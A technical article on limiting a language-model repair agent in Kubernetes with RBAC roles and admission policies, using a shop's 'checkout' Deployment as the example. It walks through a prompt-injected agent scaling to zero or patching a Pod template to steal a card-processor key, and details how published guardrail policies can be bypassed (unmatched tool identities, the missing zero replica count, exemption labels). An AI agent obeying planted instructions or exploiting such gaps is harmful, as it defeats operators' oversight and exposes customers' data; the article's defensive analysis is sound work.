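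Upgrading does not remove the old grants. To avoid breaking existing programs, the kubelet first checks for the specific permission and then falls back to `nodes/proxy`. A monitoring program that already has the broad permission keeps it, including the ability to run commands, until someone edits its role. Validation can help with that edit because roles and their bindings pass through the API server. The Kubernetes project suggests admission rules that flag or reject bindings that grant `nodes/proxy` where a narrower permission would be enough.

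## A repair agent limited by roles: what resource permissions can express

Kubernetes' developers wrote the kubelet's permissions into the API server. For most other agents, an administrator has to write the permissions, usually as RBAC rules. Suppose an online shop runs its payment page as a Deployment called `checkout`, with 6 replicas, in the namespace `shop`. The language-model agent `fixer`, with its service account in `ops`, looks after it. During one evening, `fixer` sends four requests:

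1. Scale `checkout` from 6 replicas to 8, because customers are waiting.
2. Scale `checkout` to 0, because an attacker planted an instruction in a log.
3. Change the image, to return to last week's version.
4. Delete `checkout`, with the intention of creating it again.

The shop wants the first request to succeed and the second and fourth to fail. Whether it wants the third to succeed depends on how much it trusts the agent to choose a version.

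### The parts of a rule

A new service account can do almost nothing. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, the default policies give accounts outside the `kube-system` namespace only the right to read basic information about the API. To give `fixer` more, the administrator creates a Role, which lists permissions, and a RoleBinding, which assigns them to somebody:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
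kind: Role
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: checkout-patch
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  namespace: shop
  name: fixer-checkout
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: fixer
  namespace: ops
roleRef:
  kind: Role
  name: checkout-patch
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
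```

The `apiGroups` line names the part of the API that defines the kind of object. Deployments belong to `apps`, while core kinds such as Pods and Secrets belong to a group whose name is an empty string. The `resources` line gives the kind as it appears in the request's URL, and a slash marks a subresource, as in `pods/log` for a Pod's logs. The verb `patch` covers edits to part of an object. Replacing the whole object requires `update`, and removing it requires `delete`. The optional `resourceNames` line limits the rule to particular objects. Without it, the rule covers every Deployment in `shop`.

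A Role applies in one namespace. A ClusterRole can contain the same rules but has no namespace of its own. A RoleBinding grants those rules only in the binding's namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants them in all namespaces. Podala Narasimha advises never giving an agent a ClusterRole that contains write verbs.

The binding connects an account in `ops` to a role in `shop`, so the agent's identity can be kept separate from the application it repairs. An existing binding's role is fixed, so the administrator has to delete the binding and create another to move `fixer` to a different role.

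The authorizer combines all this in a simple way, which Käldström and Hausler (2025), in *Tools and Strategies for Making the Most of Kubernetes Access Control*, draw as a tree of "or" and "and". Written out, it is:

```text
allow(request) =
  for some binding that lists the caller and covers the namespace,
  for some rule in that binding's role:
        group(request)    ∈ apiGroups
    and resource(request) ∈ resources
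    and verb(request)     ∈ verbs
    and (resourceNames is empty or name(request) ∈ resourceNames)
```

A rule grants every verb it lists on every resource it lists. For example, a rule that lists `deployments` and `deployments/scale` along with `get` and `patch` allows all four combinations. An administrator who wants the agent to read whole Deployments but change only the replica count therefore needs two rules.

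### Two roles and four requests

A second role, `checkout-scale`, differs from the first only in its name and its `resources` line:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
```

RBAC treats `deployments` and `deployments/scale` as separate resources, so neither role includes the other's permissions. An agent with `checkout-patch` can still scale the application, because it can edit `spec.replicas` in the Deployment. An agent with `checkout-scale` can set the replica count only through the subresource, and it cannot change the image or anything else in the Pod template. A working agent would also need some read permissions, which both roles omit here.

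| Request from `fixer` | With `checkout-patch` | With `checkout-scale` |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 6 to 8 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Scale from 6 to 0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the image | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete the Deployment | Refused | Refused |

The narrower role removes the image change, and it does so without any extra software or any rule about values. But it cannot tell 8 from 0, because the two requests differ only in the body:

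```text
PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout/scale
{"spec": {"replicas": 8}}

PATCH /apis/apps/v1/namespaces/shop/deployments/checkout/scale
{"spec": {"replicas": 0}}
```

Rewriting the role cannot fix this, because the formula above has no term for a field's value. *KubeFence* (2025), which proposes filtering API requests by their contents, makes the more general point that a user whom RBAC restricts to certain resources can still use, or abuse, every feature of those resources. Rejecting a request that sets the field to zero requires checking the value at admission.

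Refusing the delete request also gives only limited protection, because with either role the agent can take the payment page offline by scaling it to zero. The refusal does preserve the Deployment's configuration, so a person can restore the service by setting the replica count back to 6.

If the shop does not want `fixer` to change images, it should leave out `checkout-patch` altogether. Giving `fixer` both roles and telling it to prefer the subresource for scaling may not be enough. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

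Kubernetes defines no subresource for the image, so an administrator cannot write a role that lets the agent change the image version but not the number of replicas.

### What the rules leave out

RBAC rules can grant permissions but cannot deny them. Suppose `shop` contains twenty Deployments and the administrator wants `fixer` to patch all of them except `ledger`. The administrator has to list the other nineteen by name in `resourceNames` and extend the list whenever someone creates a Deployment. `resourceNames` also does not support patterns such as "every name that begins with `web-`".

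A broad role granted elsewhere can also make a narrow one ineffective, as the old `system:node` binding could for kubelets. If someone once gave a broad role to the group `system:serviceaccounts:ops`, which contains every service account in `ops`, then `fixer` has that role too. An administrator therefore has to check the combined permissions from all of `fixer`'s roles. Käldström and Hausler recommend `rakkess`, which lists what an identity can access, and `kubectl-who-can`, which lists the identities that can access a given resource.

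Roles cannot restrict ordinary create requests by object name because, according to the Kubernetes documentation, the server may not know the new object's name when it authorizes the request. For the fourth request in the example, an agent that deletes `checkout` in order to recreate it therefore needs permission to create Deployments of any name in `shop`. Roles also cannot restrict `deletecollection`, the verb for deleting many objects at once, by name. They can restrict the creation of subresources by the parent object's name, since the URL already contains it. Käldström and Hausler list "create objects only with certain names" among the uses of the conditional authorization that Käldström has proposed.

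Some grants expand after an administrator makes them. A wildcard (`*`) in the `resources` line covers every kind of object that exists now and every kind that someone adds later. A repair agent might also be given the built-in role `edit` because it is ready to use. Kubernetes assembles `edit` from other roles that carry a certain label, so installing an extension can add permissions to every agent with that role. The control plane overwrites manual changes to the rules of `edit`, so permissions removed by hand come back.

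Grants also don't expire on their own, because a Role or RoleBinding has no field for an end date. An agent that received `checkout-patch` for one migration keeps it until somebody deletes the binding, regardless of what happens to the agent's tokens. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* recommends periodic reviews, partly because if an attacker can create a user with the same name as a deleted one, the new user inherits any permissions that the old bindings still grant.

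*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that this arrangement suits agents poorly because administrators declare roles when they deploy a program, while an agent discovers which APIs it needs as it reasons about a task. The paper calls for permissions that depend on the agent's current goal, the step it has reached and the data it has already read. RBAC is less rigid than this criticism implies, since an administrator or another program can create and delete bindings at any time, but something outside RBAC has to decide when to do so.

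### What permission over a workload brings with it

The table understates the difference between the two roles because it covers only requests that `fixer` sends in its own name. A Pod can use the Secrets in its namespace and run as any service account there. The Kubernetes documentation therefore warns that permission to create Pods, or objects that manage Pods, implicitly includes access to the namespace's Secrets, ConfigMaps and storage, along with the API permissions of all its service accounts.

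The warning concerns creation, but patching an existing Deployment has the same effect. When `fixer` edits the Pod template, the Deployment controller creates new Pods from it. Suppose `shop` also contains a service account called `release-bot`, which may delete Deployments, and a Secret with the key for the card processor. An attacker who has taken control of `fixer` through a planted log line could use `checkout-patch` as follows:

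1. `fixer` patches the template so that the container runs a program of the attacker's choice, receives the Secret as a file and uses `release-bot` as its service account.
2. The API server authorizes the patch, because it is a patch to `checkout`.
3. The controller starts the new Pods, and Kubernetes places a token for `release-bot` inside them.
4. The program sends the card processor's key to the attacker and uses the token to delete Deployments.

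`fixer` never had permission to read a Secret or delete anything. With `checkout-scale`, the first step fails because the agent can set only the replica count. This seems a stronger argument for the subresource role than the image change is. An administrator who reads "patch deployments" as permission to repair an application may not realise that it also gives the agent the combined powers of every account in the namespace.

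The Kubernetes `edit` role lets its holder read Secrets and run Pods as any service account in the namespace, even though it does not include permission to view or modify roles. The read-only `view` role excludes Secrets because they may contain credentials.

Powerful accounts such as `release-bot` should not be in a namespace where an agent can change workloads. The Kubernetes documentation advises using separate namespaces for different levels of trust and treating boundaries within a namespace as weak. The account for `fixer` is in `ops` for the same reason. If it were in `shop`, anyone who could create a Pod there could act as the agent. The administrator should also prevent Pods from running in privileged mode, which can give access to the node and its credentials. This again requires a check at admission, because privileged mode is a value in the Pod template.

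Podala Narasimha recommends giving agents read-only roles by default and excluding four resources outright: `secrets`, `pods/exec` (running commands inside a container), `serviceaccounts/token` (issuing tokens) and the RBAC objects themselves. This is good advice, but excluding `secrets` achieves little if the same role lets an agent patch Deployments.

### Learning a role from the audit log

Administrators often do not know in advance which requests an agent will send. Käldström and Hausler observe that it is tempting to grant too much when in doubt. They suggest working from the audit log, in which the API server records requests. Liggitt's tool audit2rbac takes such a log and a username and generates a role and a binding that cover all the requests that user made.

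A program may stop at the first refusal while it is being recorded and never send its later requests, so the tool's documentation says that broad access is sometimes necessary during recording, ideally in a development environment. The log also contains refused requests, and Käldström and Hausler warn against granting permissions for those that deserved refusal. With a language-model agent, the log may also contain requests that the server allowed but the operator never wanted. If `fixer` obeyed a planted instruction during the recording, the generated role would permit the same requests again.

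audit2rbac works best with logs at the "Metadata" level, which keeps them small by leaving out the contents of requests. At this level, a patch that changed only the replica count of `checkout` is indistinguishable from one that changed the image. If `fixer` did all its scaling by editing the Deployment itself, the tool would generate the equivalent of `checkout-patch`, even though `checkout-scale` would have been enough. A person has to notice this, change the agent's scaling tool to use the subresource, and record again.

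*KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write roles. It collected audit logs, network traffic and records of process activity inside containers. Of these, it used only the audit logs for roles. A conventional program grouped the logs by service and reduced each field to its distinct values, which cut the text given to the model by up to 99.96%. The model then worked through a chain of prompts, each using the output of the one before. To create a role, it analysed the log, examined the Deployment for weaknesses, and wrote a service account, a role and a binding. To narrow an existing role, it compared the role with the log, recommended cuts and rewrote the role. A person decided whether to apply the result.

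The researchers tested *KubeGuard* on two demonstration online shops, one from Google and one from Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service, with simulated customers generating traffic. When the model created a role, precision was the share of the role's permissions that the log supported, and recall was the share of logged permissions that the role included. When the model narrowed a role, recall fell if it left an excess permission in place. F1 combines precision and recall.

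| Method | Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KubeGuard with GPT-4o | Create a role | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KubeGuard with Llama-3.1-8B | Create a role | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.607 |
| audit2rbac | Create a role | 0.208 | 1.00 | 0.343 |
| KubeGuard with GPT-4o | Narrow a role | 1.00 | 0.914 | 0.953 |
| KubeGuard with Llama-3.1-8B | Narrow a role | 0.975 | 0.758 | 0.808 |

Both models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Much of audit2rbac's low precision probably comes from grouping requests by user, whereas *KubeGuard* grouped them by Pod. If several services shared an account, audit2rbac would have given each one the combined permissions of all of them. This would matter little for an agent like `fixer` that has its own account.

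GPT-4o's performance was also fragile. Its F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.735 when Sgan Cohen and colleagues added explanations of the log format to the prompts for creating roles. Turning a list of requests into a list of permissions is mechanical, so a conventional program that groups requests correctly seems a better choice.

Newer work analyses source code. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs short functions on demand. Its tool identified the permission needed for each cloud service call in the code and compared the results with what the developers had granted. On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Wildcards account for much of this gap, since a single one can grant every action in a service. Slightly more than half of the applications had no excess permissions. *KubeCap* (2026) also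 uses static analysis, together with rules that a language model infers, but it minimises Linux capabilities, the separate pieces of administrator power that a container can hold, rather than RBAC roles.

Reading a program's code can reveal a call that logs may miss because the program makes it only once a year. For a language-model agent, though, the code does not determine which calls the agent will make. An administrator could instead analyse the agent's tools to find every request they could make. This gives an upper limit for the role's permissions, but the limit is useless if one of the tools runs arbitrary commands.

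### Emergencies missing from the log

A role derived from past use may lack a permission the agent needs in an emergency. Suppose `fixer` spends three months scaling `checkout` up and down, and the administrator derives the role `checkout-scale` from the log. If a faulty version then goes out one night, the right repair is to restore the old image, but the API server refuses the request because the role only allows scaling.

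The published tests do little to answer this objection. *KubeGuard*'s perfect score shows only that its roles matched the log, because the researchers derived the correct answers from the same log. They also ran the shops for a week to see how long recording has to last, and the audit data almost stopped changing after about 1.75 days. But the artificial customers repeat a fixed set of actions, so this result shows only how long it takes to record routine behaviour. The researchers caution that the traffic must be representative.

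A fairer test checks a learned policy against events from a later period. In *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, Sanders and Yue (2019) treat a policy as a prediction of which privileges people will need. They derived rules from one stretch of a log of 4.7 million AWS events and tested them on the next, counting the privileges the policy wrongly withheld and those it granted but nobody used. This shows whether a learned policy goes out of date. But each wrongly withheld privilege counts as one error, whether it was needed for a routine read or for a rollback that would have ended an outage, so a policy can score very well and still block the rollback.

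Policies can also generalise from the log. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D’Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for AWS that narrows a policy while keeping its structure. In the paper's example, teaching assistants can perform any kind of read anywhere in a store of student work. Based on their logged downloads, the tool limits them to downloading files from the autumn folder, including files not in the log. The resulting policies also allowed requests that the researchers had held back for testing. The tool can therefore permit new instances of a logged action, but it still removes permission for kinds of action absent from the log, and an emergency repair may be one of those.

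The objection therefore stands, but it does not justify giving `fixer` broad permissions all the time, since a missing permission is still easier to notice than an excess one. The shop can look for missing permissions before an emergency by releasing a faulty version in a test cluster and recording what the agent does. For those the test does not reveal, the administrator can write `checkout-patch` in advance and leave it unbound. The engineer on call then creates the binding during an outage and deletes it afterwards. Creating the binding takes minutes, and the engineer can easily forget to delete it.

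Parkinson and colleagues propose automating both steps. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more within limits set by its owner. Each extra permission is a lease that expires, and it draws on a budget that refills over time. The deduction is larger for more powerful permissions (they suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration), for repeated requests, and for sessions closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Deductions are 1.5 times the basic rate for a session with one of the three and three times the basic rate for a session with two. A trusted service outside the agent refuses to grant the third.

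This would stop grants from lasting forever and limit how much extra authority a hijacked agent could hold. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested it, and say its effectiveness is an open question. The `checkout` example suggests two difficulties. During a long outage, an honest agent repeatedly requests more authority, and the design counts each request more heavily against it, as it would for an attacker. The design also relies on someone labelling every permission correctly. `fixer` reads logs that outsiders can influence, and patching a Deployment both changes the system and exposes Secrets. With accurate labels, the service would always refuse `fixer` the permission to restore an image. If the person who wrote the labels overlooked the Secrets, the service would grant the permission, and `fixer` could still reach them.

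Asking a person to approve each extension is an unreliable substitute. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. If the shop wants `fixer` to restore images at night without waking anyone, it has to bind `checkout-patch` permanently and rely on a check of each patch's contents to reject patches that change anything else.

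## The same repair agent with every write checked field by field

The shop now binds both roles to `fixer` and needs a second check to take back what `checkout-patch` allows beyond restoring an image.

Kubernetes has a built-in mechanism for this, the ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. This object holds rules that the API server applies to writes in the validating phase of admission. Administrators write the rules in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language in which each program is one expression that always finishes. According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a policy has no effect until an administrator also creates a binding for it.

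### Selecting the agent's writes

The first part of the policy determines which requests it examines:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: fixer-replicas
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
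  matchConditions:
  - name: only-fixer
    expression: "request.userInfo.username == 'system:serviceaccount:ops:fixer'"
```

The values under `operations` differ from RBAC's verbs. Admission has no "patch" operation, so a patch arrives as an UPDATE. By then the API server has applied the patch to the stored object, so the rules apply to the complete result instead of the few lines the agent sent.

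The policy has to name `deployments/scale` separately because, in Kubernetes' matching rules, a resource's name does not cover its subresources. Even the wildcard `*` matches only resources, not their subresources.

The match condition limits the policy to `fixer`, so engineers can still scale `checkout`. If any match condition is false, the API server skips the policy, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 6. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*. If none is false but one produces an error, the failure policy decides. `Fail`, the default, refuses the request, and `Ignore` skips the policy. The failure policy also covers errors in the rules themselves. A rule that runs normally and returns false counts as a violation under either setting.

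### What a rule can read

CEL expressions read a fixed set of variables. The table shows what each would contain if `fixer` scaled `checkout` from 6 replicas to 8 through the subresource.

| Variable | Contents | In this request |
|---|---|---|
| `object` | The proposed object, or null for a delete | A Scale object with a count of 8 |
| `oldObject` | The stored object, or null for a create | A Scale object with a count of 6 |
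| `request` | Who is asking, the operation, and the target's name and namespace | An UPDATE of `checkout` in `shop` by `fixer` |
| `params` | A settings object that the binding selects | Null, because this policy uses none |
| `namespaceObject` | The stored record of the namespace | `shop` and its labels |
| `authorizer` | A way to ask whether the requester has some other permission | Could show whether `fixer` may delete `checkout` |

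The API server derives a Scale object from the Deployment. The Scale object's `spec` contains only the replica count, so a rule about images has nothing to check.

The `authorizer` variable lets a rule depend on whether the requester has a given permission. For example, a rule for everyone in the cluster could allow people to scale a Deployment to zero only if they may also delete it, since the two actions have much the same effect on customers.

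### Limits on the replica count

The shop wants `fixer` to keep between 2 and 20 replicas, and to change the count by no more than a factor of two in one write. If m is the stored count and n is the proposed one, this means 2 ≤ n ≤ 20 and m/2 ≤ n ≤ 2m. The rest of the policy expresses these limits:

```yaml
  variables:
  - name: newCount
    expression: "has(object.spec.replicas) ? object.spec.replicas : 0"
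  - name: oldCount
    expression: "has(oldObject.spec.replicas) ? oldObject.spec.replicas : 0"
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.newCount == variables.oldCount ||
      (variables.newCount >= 2 && variables.newCount <= 20)
    message: "fixer must keep between 2 and 20 replicas"
  - expression: >-
      variables.newCount <= 2 * variables.oldCount &&
      2 * variables.newCount >= variables.oldCount
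    message: "fixer may at most double or halve the count in one write"
```

The two variables are named expressions that the rules can reuse. They treat a missing count as zero, for a reason that matters two policies later. The second rule multiplies instead of dividing because CEL rounds down when it divides positive whole numbers. Half of 7 would become 3, and the agent could go slightly below half.

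If the application starts with 6 replicas, the limits allow any count from 3 to 12. A request for 8 passes both rules, and requests for 0 and 40 fail both. A request for 15 is within the fixed range but more than doubles the count, so only the second rule rejects it. That rule needs the current count from `oldObject`, because 15 would be allowed if the application already had 10 replicas.

The first rule accepts an unchanged replica count even if it is out of range. Suppose an engineer sets `checkout` to 30 replicas for a sale, and `fixer` then needs to restore last week's image. The policy receives the whole Deployment, including the 30, so a range check alone would reject the repair because of a number the agent didn't change.

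`fixer` also can't restart an application that somebody has scaled to zero, because its limit of twice the current count is then zero. The shop will probably want this, since a person who stops the payment page usually has a reason.

A short binding puts the policy into effect:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: fixer-replicas
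spec:
  policyName: fixer-replicas
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
```

`Deny` refuses the request, and `Audit` records the violation in the audit log. A binding can narrow the policy to certain namespaces, but this one does not, so the limits will already apply if someone later gives `fixer` a role in another namespace.

An administrator can set different limits in different places by moving the numbers into a parameter object. In a Kubernetes example, one policy has two bindings, which allow at most 3 replicas in test namespaces and 100 elsewhere. If several bindings or parameters match a request, the request has to pass the check with each of them. The binding also has to state what happens if the parameter object is missing, and if it says `Allow`, deleting the object turns off the check.

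### Allowing a new image and nothing else

The image needs its own policy, `fixer-release`, which matches only `deployments` and uses the same match condition. A rule on the registry, the server that stores images, looks simple:

```text
object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
    c.image.startsWith('registry.shop.example/'))
```

The slash at the end is essential. Without it, the rule would also accept an image from `registry.shop.example.attacker.net`.

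One of Kubernetes' published examples, which matches images to environments, shows how easily such a rule can be too weak for an agent. It checks only images whose name contains `example.com/` and, in a production namespace, requires them to start with `prod.`. An image from an unrelated registry therefore passes unchecked. The policy also exempts any Deployment labeled `exempt: true`, and anyone allowed to patch the Deployment can add that label. The policy is reasonable for catching colleagues who deploy a staging image by mistake, but a hijacked agent could bypass it by adding the one-line label.

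The registry rule alone would not stop the attack described earlier, in which `fixer` edits the Pod template to steal the card processor's key. An approved image may contain a shell, and the template can make that shell run any command. The shop therefore has to prevent other changes too.

It could list the fields that must not change. The attacker in the example mounted the Secret as a file and switched to the `release-bot` account, so an administrator might write these two rules:

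```text
object.spec.template.spec.?volumes ==
    oldObject.spec.template.spec.?volumes
object.spec.template.spec.?serviceAccountName ==
    oldObject.spec.template.spec.?serviceAccountName
```

The `.?` makes the comparison work when the field is missing. These rules block the attack as described, but the attacker can instead give a container the Secret as an environment variable, which involves no volume. If the administrator adds environment variables to the list, the attacker can put them in an init container, which runs before the main ones. A Pod template has dozens of fields, and a later version of Kubernetes can add one that no existing rule mentions.

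A list of permitted changes avoids this race. CEL can easily check that two templates are equal, but it has no simple way to check that they are equal except for the image. The shop can get around this by approving a whole template. Kubernetes has a kind of object called PodTemplate that stores one, and the release pipeline, the program that publishes new versions, could save last week's version there. The policy then uses it as a parameter:

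```yaml
  paramKind:
    apiVersion: v1
    kind: PodTemplate
  variables:
  - name: sameTemplate
    expression: "object.spec.template == oldObject.spec.template"
  validations:
  - expression: "variables.sameTemplate || object.spec.template == params.template"
    message: "fixer may install only the approved template"
  - expression: >-
      variables.sameTemplate ||
      object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
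        c.image.startsWith('registry.shop.example/'))
    message: "images must come from the shop's registry"
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.strategy == oldObject.spec.strategy &&
      object.spec.?paused == oldObject.spec.?paused &&
      object.spec.?minReadySeconds == oldObject.spec.?minReadySeconds &&
      object.spec.?revisionHistoryLimit == oldObject.spec.?revisionHistoryLimit &&
      object.spec.?progressDeadlineSeconds == oldObject.spec.?progressDeadlineSeconds &&
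      object.metadata.?ownerReferences == oldObject.metadata.?ownerReferences &&
      object.metadata.?finalizers == oldObject.metadata.?finalizers &&
      object.metadata.?labels == oldObject.metadata.?labels
    message: "fixer may not change other settings of the Deployment"
```

If the pipeline builds the approved template from the current settings and last week's image, `fixer` can change the image and nothing else in the template. The registry rule still protects against a mistake in the pipeline. The binding names the PodTemplate in a namespace where `fixer` can't write. It also sets the action for a missing parameter to `Deny`, so if the template disappears, `fixer` can no longer patch the Deployment but can still scale it through the subresource.

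The last rule covers the Deployment's fields outside its Pod template. Some of these can do damage even though they look harmless. Setting `paused` stops every later rollout, including an engineer's fix, and setting `revisionHistoryLimit` to zero removes the old versions that a rollback needs. `fixer` could also get the garbage collector to delete `checkout` by naming an owner that does not exist, just as compromised nodes could get their own Node objects deleted. This rule is still a list of forbidden changes, but the top level of a Deployment has few fields, so an administrator can check the list against the API reference after each upgrade.

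Exact templates limit the agent to installing one version. A mutating policy could, in principle, allow any image from the registry. Kubernetes' *Mutating Admission Policy* describes this newer mechanism, stable since v1.36, which uses CEL expressions to change an object rather than to accept or reject it. For each write by `fixer`, such a policy could restore the stored template and then copy in only the new image. But the API server would silently discard the agent's other edits and report success, and a language-model agent that gets a success response after changing a memory limit may draw wrong conclusions from what happens next. Rejecting the write with a clear message is better for the agent and for anyone who later reads the log.

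### A published policy, line by line

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes a policy called `agent-guardrails` for the same purpose. Podala Narasimha describes the paper's policies as illustrative and reports no tests of them. The idea is sound, but two errors would probably prevent the policy from stopping the attack it is meant for.

The policy correctly sets its failure policy to `Fail` and matches the creation, update and deletion of Deployments and StatefulSets (similar objects for applications that keep data), along with both `scale` subresources. It leaves out other kinds that run containers, such as DaemonSets and Jobs, so it relies on RBAC to keep agents away from those.

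The match condition selects usernames that begin with `system:serviceaccount:agents:`. The final colon prevents a match with a namespace called `agents-test`. But in the paper's architecture, the agents in that namespace have no route to the API server. They call tool servers, which make the changes using their own service accounts in a separate namespace. Those writes do not match the condition, so the API server would skip the policy. Podala Narasimha writes elsewhere in the paper that the bindings should match "agent and tool identities", but the printed policy covers only agents. Impersonation, which the paper also recommends, causes the same problem, because `request.userInfo` then contains the impersonated developer's name.

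The first of three rules keeps agents out of the `agents` namespace and any namespace whose name begins with `kube-`. It does not protect `agentgateway-system`, where the gateway that checks the agents' tool calls runs, so an agent with a broad enough role could replace the gateway's image. The second rule blocks deletions and works as written.

The third rule is supposed to prevent scaling to zero:

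```text
request.operation == 'DELETE' || !has(object.spec.replicas)
    || object.spec.replicas > 0
```

The first condition exempts deletions, and the middle one accepts any object without a replica count. This is harmless for a Deployment, because Kubernetes sets a missing count to 1, but it probably makes the rule ineffective for a Scale object.

The type definitions in a copy of Kubernetes' source code show why. The count in a Scale object is a plain integer marked `omitempty`, so the programming language Go leaves the field out of the encoded object when its value is zero. Scaling to zero therefore produces a Scale object without a `replicas` field. `has(object.spec.replicas)` is false, the middle condition is true, and the API server accepts the request.

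Deployments are different because their replica count is a pointer, which can be absent or point to zero. *replicationcontroller v1*, the reference for an older kind of object with the same design, explains that the pointer distinguishes an explicit zero from an unspecified value. The rule therefore rejects a patch that sets a Deployment's own count to zero, but would accept the same change through `deployments/scale`, which the standard `kubectl scale` command uses. A policy author could easily miss this because Kubernetes' *scale v1 autoscaling* describes the field only as an integer. This difference between the two routes follows from the type definition, and a single dry run on a test cluster would confirm or refute it.

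The correction is short:

```text
request.operation == 'DELETE' ||
    (has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas > 0)
```

`fixer-replicas` uses two variables because of the same problem, and this version refuses a missing count. If the rule had read `object.spec.replicas >= 2`, a Scale object with a zero count would have produced an error. The failure policy `Fail` would then have correctly refused the request, though with a confusing message, while `Ignore` would have let it through.

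Even when corrected, the rule lets an agent reduce an application from 100 replicas to 1. It also places no limit on the Pod template, so an agent can still install a broken image or read the namespace's Secrets through a new Pod.

Podala Narasimha uses this policy as the last defence in an example attack. An attacker plants a log line that leads an agent to try to scale `checkout` to zero, someone has misconfigured the gateway, and the API server is supposed to reject the write. But the write would come from a tool server's account, which the policy as printed does not match, so the API server would not check it. If an administrator corrected only the match condition, the write would probably still get through because of the missing zero.

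### Other ways a field rule can miss

Leaving out a subresource is a common mistake. Red Hat's issue tracker describes two policies in OpenShift, its Kubernetes product, that check changes to MachineSets, which control groups of machines. The policies did not check writes made through the `scale` subresource. Adding `scale` to the list of resources they cover would not have been enough, because their rules refer to fields that a Scale object lacks. The issue suggests writing separate policies.

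The older tool Gatekeeper can have the same gap. In the forum post *Imperative "kubectl scale deploy busybox --replicas=15" command does NOT prevent scaling* on Gatekeeper's discussion forum, hikkart describes setting a maximum of 4 replicas and then scaling to 15 without being refused.

Changing another kind of object can also have the same effect as changing the one the policy protects. A HorizontalPodAutoscaler configures a controller to adjust an application's replica count according to its load. If `fixer` could write one for `checkout`, it could set the maximum to 1. The controller would then reduce `checkout` to one replica under its own identity, and a policy that selects `fixer` would not examine that write.

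KEDA, an extension that scales applications in response to events such as messages in a queue, gives an idea of the work involved. Its *Admission Webhooks* documentation uses two policies to limit applications to 10 replicas, one for KEDA's own ScaledObjects and another for autoscalers, Deployments and ReplicaSets (the objects through which a Deployment manages its Pods).

This problem became more serious with Kubernetes v1.37, which by default allows a minimum of zero for autoscalers that use object or external metrics, such as the length of a queue. CPU and memory metrics do not qualify, because they need running Pods. Earlier versions allowed a minimum of zero only if an administrator had turned on an experimental feature. A policy author who relied on the API to reject that value now needs a rule for it.

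Hockin (2019) raised this problem in *"breaking change" by expanding allowed values* when reviewing a change that would allow 0 in a field where Kubernetes had refused it. He noted that validators and other tools might have copied the old rule. Adding a permitted value seems harmless to an API's maintainers, but it can open a gap in a policy that someone else wrote years earlier.

Many clusters automatically add a helper container, called a sidecar, to applications. If a mutating module adds it to Deployments, the registry rule may reject a patch because of a container that wasn't in `fixer`'s patch. If the module adds it only to new Pods, as in Kubernetes' example of a network proxy, a policy on Deployments doesn't check it. Rules about what finally runs on a machine therefore have to apply to Pods, where the request comes from a controller instead of the agent.

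Missing fields cause errors elsewhere too. CEL's `has()` tests whether an object has a certain field, but a label is a key in a map, and the test for a key is `'environment' in object.metadata.labels`. The two tests are easy to confuse, and EraYaN, in *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy page does not clearly explain the differences between has() and in*, asked the project to clarify its documentation.

A request passes only if the rule's expression is true, so an author can also write a rule backwards. An example in Kubernetes' documentation is supposed to record Deployments with more than 50 replicas, but its validation rule is `object.spec.replicas > 50`. Binding that policy with `Deny` would block every Deployment with 50 replicas or fewer.

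When an administrator saves a policy, the API server rejects syntax errors and checks the rules against the types they apply to. Writing `object.replicas` instead of `object.spec.replicas` produces a warning in the policy's status, but the policy still takes effect. With `Fail`, the typo would make the policy refuse every write it matches. The type check ignores wildcards, custom kinds of object, and any types after the first ten. Neither check would detect the missing zero in `agent-guardrails`, because every field there exists and has the right type.

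### What no field rule can do

Like any admission check, a field rule can't grant access or restrict ordinary reads. It also can't read other objects, apart from the namespace record and the parameters. `fixer-replicas` can't check whether the cluster has room for 20 replicas, whether the database behind `checkout` is already overloaded, or whether an engineer has declared an incident. Another program could write such facts into a parameter object, but the rule would then depend on that program to keep them up to date.

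A policy also keeps no record of earlier writes. `fixer` can't go from 6 replicas to 20 at once, but it can go to 12 and then to 20 a second later. It can also get from 6 to 2 by going to 3 first. The doubling rule stops a single badly wrong number, such as one with an extra digit, but it doesn't slow down an agent that keeps making permitted writes, which together can do harm. Limiting changes per hour requires a component that counts them.

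The policy is itself an object in the cluster, so an agent with permission to delete it or its binding could remove the limit. `fixer` does not have that permission.

### Webhooks, Gatekeeper and Kyverno

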